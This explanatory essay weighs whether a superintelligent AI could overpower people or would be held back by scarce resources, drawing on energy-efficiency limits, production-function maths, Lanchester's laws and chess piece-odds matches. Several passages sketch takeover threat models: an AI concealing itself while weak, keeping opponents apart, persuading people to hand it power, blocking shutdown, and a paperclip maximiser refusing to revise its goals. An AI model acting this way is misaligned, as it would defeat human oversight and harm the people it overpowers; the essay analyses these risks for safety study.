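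One reply is that the difference in brains made the culture possible. A chimpanzee with access to a university library can't learn physics. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky writes that no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual output. His informal impression is that better-designed minds generally matter more than larger or faster ones, and that having more minds matters least. He also recognises the problem that Vinding raises, and asks how much credit should go to humans being individually smarter and how much to a one-time gain from being able to accumulate knowledge. There may be no simple way to divide the credit, because human brains achieved little without culture but were needed for it to begin.

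The uniqueness of these steps also doesn't imply that only such steps bring great power. Patel mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. His cleverness brought him little power, but Britain had many people like him, and Patel thinks they helped it build a global empire. The people Britain conquered also had language and cumulative technology. Britain's technology was more advanced, which Vinding would call a quantitative difference, and this was enough to conquer them. We also can't rule out further steps from zero to one, since no one could have listed language as a missing ability before it existed.

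Another reply is that an AI wouldn't have to build a culture from nothing. Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, and these models can use programming languages, databases and any machine connected to a computer. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI starts with whatever technology humans have at the time. The thousands of years between the first humans and the steam engine are therefore a poor guide to how long an AI would need.

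This reply weakens both the chimpanzee comparison and Vinding's criticism of it. Chimpanzees had no library of knowledge when humans began to build one, but people will have the same library as the AI, along with most of the factories. An AI's advantage would have to come from how it used what both sides share. That advantage might be considerable, because a developer can copy a trained system, with everything it has learned, as often as the available computers allow, whereas a person takes decades to master one or two fields and then has to teach each student from the beginning. But we have to estimate the size of this advantage from what we know about AI systems, since the history of apes tells us little about it.

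### A related charge about goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also object that the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two ways, but their objection concerns an AI's goals. In their reconstruction, the argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the "orthogonality thesis", named by Bostrom, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

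Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater and includes the ability to step back and reconsider what one is doing. The orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

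Müller and Cannon's main example is a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The existing program plays better than any human but is harmless, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, the improved version would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can have these thoughts would never think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

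Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the system could consider this thought and still have no reason to act on it. An AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Since it hasn't changed its goal yet, it would still judge "better" by the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would decide against it. Häggström allows for exceptions. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first one changed its goal, and promised to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it did, the first AI would change its goal for the sake of the paperclips. All of this is reasoning about means to an end, so Häggström sees no need for another kind of intelligence.

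Häggström also separates the ability to consider a claim from the willingness to accept it. A highly intelligent system can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, and will reject it because it is intelligent. Likewise, if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim that it is bad to kill everyone, other things being equal, is false. He accepts that giving "bad" an objective meaning, independent of anyone's goals, could rescue Müller and Cannon's position, but only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true. He adds that objective morality might not favour human survival anyway, for example if it required us to turn all matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

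People do reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, which is some evidence for Müller and Cannon's view. Häggström suggests that this happens because people are confused about their final goals or don't have any. His paperclip maker has no such confusion, but only because he stipulates that it has one stable goal, and he admits that his defence is slightly circular here. A real AI might have vague and conflicting aims, more like a person, and might revise them for better or worse.

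Even so, defenders of the argument can repair it by using "intelligence" throughout to mean skill at reasoning and planning in many fields, including the ability to see a problem in a wider context. A system with enough of this skill might be able to evade human control, and the skill doesn't guarantee that reflection would lead the system to goals that are good for people. There is a risk even if reflection might fail to do this in only some systems. The repaired argument is logically valid, but it doesn't show how likely bad goals are, and Thorstad's doubts about that remain. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

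## The case that resources are the limit

Most of the arguments for the resource objection appear in Vinding's reply to Gloor. They range from the physics of engines to the history of economic growth, and some are much stronger than others. Grace raises a separate doubt about how much cleverness helps anyone win.

### How efficient machines already are

Vinding writes that most of our machines and energy technology already run at 15 to 40 percent of "the maximum physical limit". A machine at 15 percent could become at most about 6.7 times as efficient, and one at 40 percent could become at most 2.5 times as efficient. He concludes that their efficiency could double a couple of times at most.

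The physicist Tom Murphy gives similar numbers in *Can Economic Growth Last?* (Do the Math, 2011), with car engines at 15 to 25 percent and power plants at 30 to 40 percent. But these are shares of the energy in the fuel, and an engine that runs on heat can't convert all of that energy even in principle. The largest share it can convert is 1 − Tc/Th, where Th is the temperature of its hot part and Tc that of its surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. For a power plant at 1,500 kelvin in surroundings at 300 kelvin, the maximum is 80 percent, so a plant that converts 40 percent can at most double its efficiency. If Vinding's range comes from figures like these, he has overstated how much engines can improve, and correcting the mistake strengthens his case. Electric motors have even less room to improve, since they are already around 90 percent efficient according to Vinding's 2021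 follow-up, *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*.

Heating has much more room for improvement. A furnace can turn nearly all its fuel into warmth, but a heat pump moves warmth in from outside, and an ideal one would need only about a tenth of the energy. Cullen and Allwood (2010), in *Theoretical efficiency limits in energy conversion devices*, compared the world's devices with their theoretical limits and found that energy conversion is only 11 percent efficient overall. That is a headroom of about nine, but nobody expects every device to reach its theoretical limit. *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency* uses the best efficiency engineers could technically achieve, and estimates that devices at this limit would cut the United Kingdom's final energy demand by only 25 percent. By that measure the headroom is 1.33, which is less than Vinding allowed.

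The best reply is that an efficient engine can still serve an inefficient system. A car with an excellent engine may move more than a tonne of metal to take one person to the shops. In *Reducing energy demand*, Cullen, Allwood and Borgstein (2011) calculated that the world could cut its energy use by 73 percent through practical design changes to the vehicles, buildings and other systems that engines and heaters serve. That is a headroom of 3.7. If the British figure for devices held worldwide, the combined headroom would be 3.7 × 1.33, or about five.

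Good design alone would also not be enough to achieve some of these savings. In New Scientist's *Efficiency could cut world energy use over 70 per cent* (2011), Allwood admits that the 300-kilogram cars he envisions would be at risk in collisions with today's heavier cars. People would have to replace much of the fleet first. But Nick Eyre, an energy researcher at Oxford, told the magazine that some of the team's other assumptions may be too cautious, since architects can already design buildings that need less heating than the standard the team used.

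A headroom of five is still within Vinding's range, so his claim holds up fairly well for energy, but only if we keep the services fixed. Two people who meet by video call instead of flying save far more fuel than any improvement to the aircraft could.

Computer chips are an important exception because AI runs on them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that the standard kind of chip could become roughly 200 times more energy-efficient than it was at the time. This estimate is an upper bound, meant to be accurate only to within about a factor of ten, but even a roughly 20-fold improvement would be well outside Vinding's range. Someone would still have to manufacture the better chips, which leads to his next argument.

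### A chain of physical steps

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human. Vinding asks how much sooner its hardware would have been ready if a team of superhuman minds had worked on it. Miners would still have had to dig up the materials, and others to refine, transport and assemble them. He guesses the work would have gone somewhat faster, but not close to twice as fast. He also points out that nobody knows more than a tiny part of how to make such a machine, because the knowledge is spread across the whole economy.

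Whether Vinding's guess is right depends on how much of the time goes into thinking. Suppose a new chip takes four years, two for design and two for building the production line and making the chips. If design took no time, the chip would arrive in two years, or twice as fast. If design had originally taken three of the four years, eliminating that time would make the chip arrive four times as fast. Vinding in effect assumes that thinking takes well under half the time, but he doesn't offer a measurement.

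A better designer can also change the steps themselves. A factory may take two years to build no matter who designs it, but a good design might waste less, use more common materials or leave out a whole stage of production, so each two-year step would achieve more. Better planning can also shorten the time materials spend waiting for a missing part or an available ship. These gains would build up over a decade, but they would do little for an AI that needed a new factory within a month, because existing machines have to build the first improved ones.

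Like the example of waking up with an IQ of 200, this argument mostly doesn't apply to software. The physical chain limits only how many computers there are to run software.

### Ideas that waited for hardware

According to Vinding, much of modern machine learning consists of ideas that researchers had decades ago but couldn't use until computers became powerful enough. AlphaZero became superhuman at its games in less than 24 hours, but it ran on hardware that had taken decades to develop and used an algorithm that many people had worked on for years. If researchers already had to wait for better computers to use their good ideas, an AI with more ideas might have to wait for them too.

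In his 2021 follow-up, Vinding addressed the rapid growth between 2012 and 2018 in the compute used for the largest AI training runs. He argued that this growth didn't appear to have continued after 2018, and that DeepMind's mounting losses made it look unsustainable. The first claim has not held up, since developers went on to train models with far more compute than any 2018 system had used, and investors paid for it. This counts against his expectation of slow progress, but it fits his argument about hardware rather well, because AI improved so much as developers used so much more compute.

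But even if old ideas needed new hardware, the hardware may not have been enough, and good ideas may still have been scarce. Vinding himself mentions "adjustments and tinkering" that nobody could have foreseen at the design stage. Some of the ideas were also new. Researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, though computers from several years earlier could have run a small one.

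History also includes only the ideas that people had. Those ideas needed big computers, but a much better researcher might have found methods that needed less computing power. The human brain learns on about 20 watts, which suggests that such methods exist, and measured algorithmic progress shows that people keep finding some of them. So the history supports the claim that human researchers needed more hardware, but it doesn't show how much an AI would need.

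### Whether firms already use their computers well

Gloor imagined copying the best AI researchers as software and running a hundred of them at high speed. Vinding replies that the same chips could run design programs, simulations and equation solvers, which already help to improve technology. He argues that companies run these programs because they are among the best uses of their computers, so he doubts that replacing them with humanlike minds would bring much more progress. He adds that in modern research the computers often work at full capacity while the researchers sleep, in which case the researchers' need for rest doesn't hold the work back.

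This is a reasonable argument about things that firms already know how to do. If a company could double the value of its computers by rearranging its programs, it would have a strong incentive to do so before its competitors. Even here the argument has limits. *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency* concludes that for most technologies, catching up with the best available equipment matters more than research into better equipment. Many owners may have good reasons to keep an old boiler, since a new one costs money, but their boilers still fall some way short of the best that people know how to build.

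The argument is much weaker for abilities that no program has yet had. A firm can't choose to run a program that doesn't exist, so we can't infer from its present choices what the program would be worth. Vinding's own essay, written in 2018, gives good examples of things that people could do and computers couldn't: have meaningful conversations, learn fast from a few examples, experience and express feelings, and look like a real human, which many service jobs seem to require. He also said that computers can't repair their own hardware.

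Language models can now discuss almost any subject with people. They can also, to a large extent, learn from a few examples. When a user shows a model a few cases of a new task, it will often carry on correctly, although it may keep none of this for the next conversation. AI systems can express feelings in words and in a synthetic voice, but whether they experience any is an open question. Nobody has built a robot that passes for a living person face to face, and computers still depend on people to repair them.

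Vinding used most of the list to argue that machines would take over human work gradually. His arguments about resources don't need it, since a computer that can hold a conversation doesn't make ore travel any faster. But the list does undermine his inference from what firms do with their computers. A company that ran simulations on its chips in 2018 had no program that could talk to customers and write code, so its choice didn't show that simulations were more valuable. Companies have since spent enormous sums on chips to run such programs. Self-repair is the item that most helps the resource objection, because an AI still needs people to mend its servers.

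### Computing power and economic growth

For decades, computing power grew exponentially while economic growth stayed fairly stable or declined slightly. Vinding takes this as evidence that economies need much more than information processing. He borrows an explanation from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who suggested that "what is essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth.

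*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a 2017 analysis of what would happen to economic growth if AI replaced people in producing ideas. Growth could in principle accelerate without limit, which economists call a growth singularity, but in practice the sectors that are hard to improve would keep it bounded. A related effect is Baumol's cost disease, in which things that are hard to improve become expensive compared with everything else, and further progress in the easy things matters less and less. For example, playing a string quartet takes four people as long as it did two hundred years ago, while factories now make goods with far less labour.

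In Do the Math, Murphy supposes that a tenth of all energy goes on direct heating. Perfect heat pumps would cut the energy used for heating tenfold, but total energy use would fall by only 9 percent. Even heating that used no energy would save only 10 percent. Similarly, once calculation is cheap, making it a thousand times cheaper may do little for an economy that is short of houses and nurses.

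The best reply is that earlier computers took over only some mental work. They did the calculations, but people still had to design the products, negotiate the contracts and run the firms. Growth in those decades may therefore have been slow because people remained the bottleneck in thinking, in which case it is little guide to the effects of an AI that did all the thinking. The physical bottlenecks would remain, and economists disagree about how much they would matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* reports that in a model by Jones and Tonetti (2026), AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but slowly improving human labour still holds growth back. In a model by Davidson and colleagues (2026), growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Roughly, a bottleneck doesn't matter for long if a machine soon takes over the task that causes it. We can't infer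 from past growth rates how fast that would happen with AI.

We also don't know how the economy would have grown without computers. Vinding cites research suggesting that new ideas are becoming harder to find. If so, growth might have fallen much further without computers, which would mean they contributed a lot even though growth appears stable.

### Machines that already help to design machines

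Good's intelligence explosion starts when machines begin to design better machines. The software engineer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argued in 2010 that this had been going on for years. His main example is Intel, which uses teams of engineers and computers to design its chips. Faster chips give Intel more powerful computers, which can run better simulations and take over more of the design work, and so help Intel make even faster chips. Yet Intel's growth slowed as it became larger, and so did Google's, whether measured by revenue, employees or servers. Naam accepts that such feedback loops are powerful, but says that other feedback tends to slow them down.

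Vinding adds that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy. They would then have to grow the whole economy, which people and machines are already working on.

The reply is that Intel's engineers didn't get faster with each generation of chips. Suppose a new chip takes ten months of engineers' work and ten months of computing, and each generation of chips halves the computing time. The first chip takes 20 months, the next 15, then 12.5. No chip takes less than ten months, so the feedback from faster chips can at most double the pace. If machines also did the engineers' work and sped up at the same rate, the times would be 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 months. Good was worried about this second case, which Intel's history doesn't cover because its engineers were human.

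If each chip also needs ten months in a factory, which faster thinking doesn't shorten, then successive chips take 30, 20, 15 and 12.5 months, and never less than ten, even with machines doing all the design work. Naam's example is therefore good evidence against an explosion in chips. It is weaker evidence against one in AI software, which needs compute for experiments but no factory. The example also assumes that each halving of design time is as easy as the last, which may be false.

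Grace points out more generally that technology has always helped people improve technology, and that such loops can run at very different speeds. Finding one is therefore not enough to show that there will be an explosion, nor does the slow loop at Intel mean that a loop in AI research would be slow.

### Clever AI against people with tools

Grace also doubts that greater intelligence would let AI systems overpower people. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks brought to him from across the ocean. Like Vinding, she attributes this difference to accumulated knowledge rather than individual intelligence. She also credits the banks and communications that let huge numbers of people work together.

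Intelligence also seems to bring only a moderate advantage within a single society. Grace cites rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only somewhat cleverer than average, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power. She knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh disadvantages in all of these.

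One might answer that people are too similar in intelligence for such comparisons to show much. Grace replies that in chess, at least, the range of human ability is wide. Vinding also thinks the best humans are close to the limit. He gives the highest human chess rating as 2,882 and cites estimates of about 3,600 for perfect play, a gap of roughly 700 points, and suspects that many other complex skills are similar. But under the usual formula for chess ratings, a player who is 718 points ahead can expect to score

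1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−718/400)) ≈ 0.98,

or 98 points out of every 100. A gap that looks small next to the whole range of human ability would still be crushing in a match. What chess leaves out is that both players start with the same pieces, whereas people would start with almost all of the world's money, land and machines.

People would also have AI tools of their own. Grace, writing in 2022, points out that an AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. She sees three possible advantages for the agent: people may be unable to build an equivalent tool, the agent can keep the final goal in mind at every step, and it can use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool. She thinks the last advantage matters mainly for small, quick tasks. For example, being good at mental arithmetic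 may save someone money on groceries, but it gives little advantage in buying a house, because any buyer will take the time to find a calculator.

That is less reassuring where many quick decisions add up, as in defending a computer network. A person with tools also has to check the tools' work. If the tools do nearly all the thinking, the person can check only a small part of it and has to trust the rest.

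Grace expects trust to be a problem for AI agents as well. An employer who can't tell what an agent's goals are has a reason to prefer people with simpler tools, even if the agent does slightly better work. Employers may also pay the agent's owner rather than the agent. AI systems could then do excellent work for years without gaining any property or influence of their own.

Grace makes a large concession, however, in guessing that AI systems will be better than people at sharing knowledge and coordinating, which were Bob's advantages over Alice. On her account, then, the power of AI systems would depend heavily on whether people employ them, pay them, listen to them and give them legal rights. People could refuse, but she also imagines AI systems persuasive enough that someone might willingly hand them power.

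## How skill and resources trade against each other

The resource objection depends partly on how far extra thinking can make up for scarce resources. Economists study such questions with production functions, which are formulas that give the output from any combination of inputs. A standard one is simple enough to work through by hand.

### What a hundred times more thinking adds

Let R be the resources someone has, and S the cognitive work that goes into directing them. Output, Y, is then

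Y = [0.5 R^r + 0.5 S^r]^(1/r)

where r sets how easily each input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead, which is 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of 0 means that neither input can replace the other, as with left and right shoes. The higher the elasticity, the better extra thinking makes up for missing resources.

If R and S are both 1, output is 1 at every elasticity. Raising S to 100 while R stays at 1 is like the delivery firm keeping its ten vans but doing a hundred times as much planning.

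At an elasticity of 0, output equals the smaller input. It stays at 1, and the extra planning achieves nothing.

At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and raising a number to the power of −1 means dividing 1 by it, so S^r is 1/100. Half of 1 plus half of 0.01 is 0.505, and 1 divided by 0.505 is about 1.98. More planning shrinks the S term towards zero, but the R term stays at 0.5, so output cannot exceed 1/0.5, or 2.

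At an elasticity of 1, r is 0, so we can't use the formula directly without dividing by zero. But as r approaches 0, output approaches the square root of R × S, which is 10. Output has no ceiling in this case, although every tenfold rise in output takes a hundredfold rise in S.

At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, so we take square roots. Half of 1 plus half of 10 is 5.5, and squaring that gives 30.25.

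| Elasticity | Output if S doubles | Output if S rises a hundredfold | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30.25 | none |

Past experience is a poor guide to the elasticity. When S only doubles, elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2 give outputs between 1.33 and 1.46, so an economist with slightly noisy data could mistake one for another. But when S rises a hundredfold, the largest output is about fifteen times the smallest.

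Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital often come from settings where the ratio of the two varies only about twofold. The note's range for these estimates corresponds to elasticities of about 0.45 to 0.87, which, with equal weights, would put the ceiling anywhere from 1.8 to about 100. For AI research, Forethought guesses that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1.

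These estimates also measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, which may differ from what happens when its workers become cleverer or faster. A hundred average planners might all miss a route that one brilliant planner would see. The elasticity also seems to be higher over longer periods. Forethought cites a hypothesis by the economist Charles Jones that firms can't use a sudden influx of labour well at first, but later invent methods that suit it. If a delivery firm with ten vans hired a hundred planners, it would initially have little for them to do, but after a year they might have redesigned the business around parcel lockers that need far fewer vans.

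### Which input is already plentiful

The formula treats the two inputs alike. At an elasticity of 0.5, someone with ordinary thinking and a hundred times the resources also gets an output of 1.98. A low elasticity therefore doesn't favour the resource objection by itself, because adding only resources helps as little as adding only thinking. The objection also requires that thinking is already plentiful compared with resources.

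Suppose thinking is plentiful, with S starting at 10 and R at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, output starts at about 1.82. The ceiling is still 2, so even unlimited thinking would add only a tenth, which is a headroom of 1.1. If thinking is scarce instead, and S starts at 0.1, output starts at about 0.18 and the headroom is 11. The first case resembles the well-run delivery firm and the second the badly run one, even though the elasticity and the resources are the same in both.

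The ceiling also depends on the weights, which are equal here. If resources had a weight of 0.1 in the formula and thinking 0.9, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 10 instead of 2. With the weights reversed, it would be 1.11. Route planning and steelmaking may have very different weights, so someone would have to check them for each activity.

### When strength is relative

The outcome of a contest depends on how much each side can do compared with the other. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out the best-known formulas for this in 1916 to describe how two armies wear each other down. M. Osipov had published similar equations in Russia a year earlier.

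Say that one army has A soldiers and the other has B. The quality of a soldier, a for the first army and b for the second, is the number of enemies he can put out of action per hour. If every soldier can aim at any enemy, the first army loses b × B soldiers an hour and the second loses a × A. It follows that the difference

a × A² − b × B²

stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive, the first army still has soldiers left when the second has none. An army's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why people call this the square law.

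Suppose 100 soldiers face 1,000. If the soldiers in the larger army have a quality of 1, its strength is 1,000², or a million. The smaller army's strength is its soldiers' quality times 100², or 10,000, so they need a quality of 100 to match the larger army. The larger army has ten times as many guns and a tenth as many targets, so each soldier in the smaller army faces a hundred times as much fire as each soldier in the larger one.

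The linear law describes soldiers who can fight only one at a time, for example with spears in a narrow pass. Most of the larger army has to wait its turn, so strength is quality multiplied by numbers, and the 100 soldiers need only ten times the quality. The linear law also applies when both sides fire blindly into the same area, because a small force is harder to hit. Real battles often have features of both laws, and some analysts compromise by raising numbers to the power of 1.5, which means the 100 need about 32 times the quality.

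Good planning can change which law applies. Suppose the 100 soldiers fight their enemy as ten groups of 100, one at a time. Under the square law, each group uses up 10,000 of the soldiers' strength, so all ten use up 100,000, and the soldiers need a quality of only 10 instead of 100. An AI that could keep its opponents from acting together would have a similar advantage, but it would first need the means to keep them apart.

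Lanchester's laws describe attrition, and they fail when something else decides the battle. The square law assumes that each shot removes at most one soldier and that losses build up gradually, so it doesn't fit nuclear weapons or a surprise attack that destroys half an army at once. It also assumes that all of each army is fighting. Neither law allows for soldiers who surrender, change sides or run out of food, and the ratio of army sizes has predicted the winners of historical battles poorly.

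"Quality" includes weapons as well as cognitive ability. A soldier with a machine gun puts more enemies out of action than one with a rifle, however clever either soldier is, and the machine gun is a resource. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who studied European armies with similar weapons, thought that even the most talented commander would find it very difficult to beat an enemy twice as strong. Because the weapons were similar, his opinion is about as close as military history comes to isolating the value of thinking, but it is based only on human commanders.

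### Chess with missing pieces

Chess lets us measure skill and resources separately. Elo ratings measure skill by predicting how many points one player will score against another. The stronger player can vary the resources by giving "odds", which means starting without some of their pieces.

Vinding's estimate of about 3,600 for perfect play, some 700 points above the best human, now looks low. CCRL (2026), a group that rates chess programs by playing them against each other, put Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 in May. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4,103 in Fischer Random chess, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. But Elo ratings compare players only within one pool of opponents, so we can't simply subtract a human rating from these. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* prints a chatbot's paraphrase of an argument by the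 chess journalist Frederic Friedel, which puts an essentially unbeatable machine at roughly 4,000 on the human scale. The best human could expect about 16 points from 1,000 games against a player rated 3,600, and fewer than two against one rated 4,000.

Vinding is right that a ceiling exists, since nobody can play better than perfectly. But his estimate doesn't measure how many pieces a better player could do without. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested this by playing Stockfish 14. titotal is an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1,100, compared with roughly 3,549 for the program. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it started without two bishops, they were about even. With only a rook missing, titotal needed about fifty games to win one, and with only a knight missing, titotal lost every game. titotal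 concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

Stockfish was not the best program for this test. It looks for moves that work against the best replies, and without a queen it has almost none. A player in that position does better by setting traps that a person is likely to fall into. Ordinary versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, had similar trouble. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), by the program's developers, reports that it played much worse as more pieces went missing and seemed to play as if missing bishops were still on the board. So the developers trained special versions to give odds. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains that these versions trained against programs that imitate human players.

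The special versions are much harder to beat. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes a report by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin had an extra knight and at least an hour for each of eight games, but won by only 4.5 points to 3.5. Later that month Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8.5 to 0.5 with an extra knight and three minutes per game plus two seconds a move. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, by then the world number two, lost 14 to 2 in a similar series.

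The most careful test with a larger handicap took place in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook against club players and masters with an average rating of 2,166. The players each had ninety minutes plus thirty seconds a move, and prize money gave them a reason to try. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, although it moved at blitz speed and ran on a home computer that played up to twelve games at once. Everyone who beat it played with an accuracy of at least 97 percent, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with 90 to 92 percent. Kaufman estimates that in slow games against Leela, a player rated about 2,400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2,600 with an extra knight.

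In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and international masters, the next rank down, played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move. Only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 points to 14, after a losing record on his first day.

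These results need some caution. The people who run the bots published most of them, and many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that records from casual online games overstate the program's strength, because people who start winning get bored and leave, and others copy its fast pace and play worse than usual. Leela does much worse in slow games, where a person has more time and makes fewer mistakes for it to exploit. With a rook missing, it performed at a rating of about 2,909 in blitz against some of the world's best players, but at 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem.

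Even so, Leela's skill is worth far more than titotal's experiment suggested. By the usual count of piece values, a full set is worth 39 points and a set without a rook 34, so the Jerusalem players had about 15 percent more material and still lost 22 to 9. The ceiling on perfect play limits how well a machine can do against a perfect opponent, but people make mistakes, and a machine can gain more from them than the quality of its own moves would suggest.

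Resources and skill also depend on each other in chess. In a comment that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, 600 to a player rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose it. Skill is also worth less with fewer pieces. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played about fifteen ordinary games and had lost repeatedly to a version of Leela without a queen. When Leela started without its bishops and knights, the same reader won after about nine games. With so few pieces, Leela had few possible moves, and a beginner could check that each one was harmless.

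### Why chess is a poor model of a struggle for power

In chess, both players see the whole board and take turns, and neither can bring in pieces from outside the game or recruit the opponent's. titotal accepts that secrets, betrayals, new technology and far more strategies to choose from would help the more intelligent side in a real conflict. A reader of the post added that a hostile AI wouldn't announce itself while it was weak, so people might not notice the contest until they had lost much of their advantage in resources.

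Other differences favour people. The challenges bar players from using chess programs, but in a real conflict people would have their own AI systems. A person with an extra rook and a copy of Stockfish would hardly ever lose to Leela. titotal similarly suggests that people working with a less intelligent AI they can control might defeat a much more intelligent one.

Leela has also had a lot of practice. By December 2025, its odds-playing versions had played more than a million games online, in addition to their training, and they could lose a game without consequence. An AI that tried to seize power might get only one attempt, against opponents it had never fought. The AI's handicap could also be far larger than a queen. titotal imagines all the world's armed forces against an AI that still relies on people for electricity and servers.

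The chess results are therefore good evidence that an advantage in resources doesn't guarantee victory over a much more skilful opponent. But we can't infer from them how large an advantage would be enough outside chess, and the answer probably differs between computer hacking and a land war, for example.

### Where the two positions part

Someone can accept all of these calculations and still take either side. The two positions rest on different answers to seven questions.

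1. **How much headroom is there?** The power argument needs a lot of headroom in only some important tasks, and engines and furnaces needn't be among them.

2. **How well can thinking replace resources?** If the elasticity is well below 1, thinking soon reaches a ceiling. If it is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, though progress may become expensive. The ceiling may also be too far away to matter. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.9, it is 512 times the starting output.

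3. **Is the stock of resources fixed?** If R and S both rise a hundredfold in the formula, output rises a hundredfold at every elasticity. The ceiling therefore binds only an AI that can't acquire more resources.

4. **Do speed and copies count as intelligence or as resources?** Suppose a company buys a hundred times as many chips and runs a hundred times as many copies of an AI. Someone who counts the copies as cognitive work will say that thinking has increased a hundredfold. Someone who counts the chips as resources will say that the company has simply bought more resources. They can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about which side it supports.

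5. **Is the rival a person or equipped humanity?** Leela faces one unaided player at each board. An AI seeking power over humanity would face a whole equipped society, unless people failed to work together or didn't notice the threat.

6. **How much power does a catastrophe need?** Some harms need few resources, and an AI might also block people's attempts to switch it off without being able to replace them. An estimate of how fast AI could raise output doesn't settle either possibility.

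7. **Is the limit a delay or a ceiling?** If an AI needs ten times the resources it has, and its stock grows by 10 percent a year, it will have to wait about 24 years. If the stock doubles every year, it will wait a little over three. A true ceiling, such as the energy in a litre of fuel, doesn't move at all. Many of the objection's examples are shortages that would end if someone built more machines, so they slow an AI down without capping what it can eventually do.

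Which argument is right depends most on the answers about headroom and acquiring resources. The table covers an AI that is much better at thinking than people and has goals that conflict with theirs.

| | Resources are easy to obtain | Resources are hard to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| **Headroom is large** | The power argument is at its strongest. The AI gets far more from what it has and can quickly add to it. | The AI's power depends on what it starts with. It could be dangerous if people have already given it many chips or control of important systems. |
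| **Headroom is small** | The AI gains power by accumulating resources, as a company or a state does. People have to watch who supplies it. | The resource objection is at its strongest. The AI can do little more than anyone else with the same resources, though it may still win close contests. |

An AI can move between these boxes. If persuasion or investing has a lot of headroom, an AI could use its skill there to get resources that are otherwise hard to obtain, then apply them to tasks with little headroom. This could move it from the upper right box to the upper left. People can also move it back, for example by checking who is buying chips or by refusing to let an AI own property.

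## Computing power as a limit on AI research

The power argument depends on someone developing AI systems that far exceed people in cognitive ability. If AI systems took over that research, they might make very fast progress even without new chips. The resource objection at this stage is that AI research requires experiments, which take compute, and even brilliant researchers can't get more compute just by thinking.

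### How AI could improve itself on the same chips

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Suppose a company has AI that can do everything its researchers do, and enough chips to run 10,000 copies. The copies discover a method that gives the same performance with half the compute. The company can now run 20,000 copies on the same chips, and all of them start looking for the next improvement.

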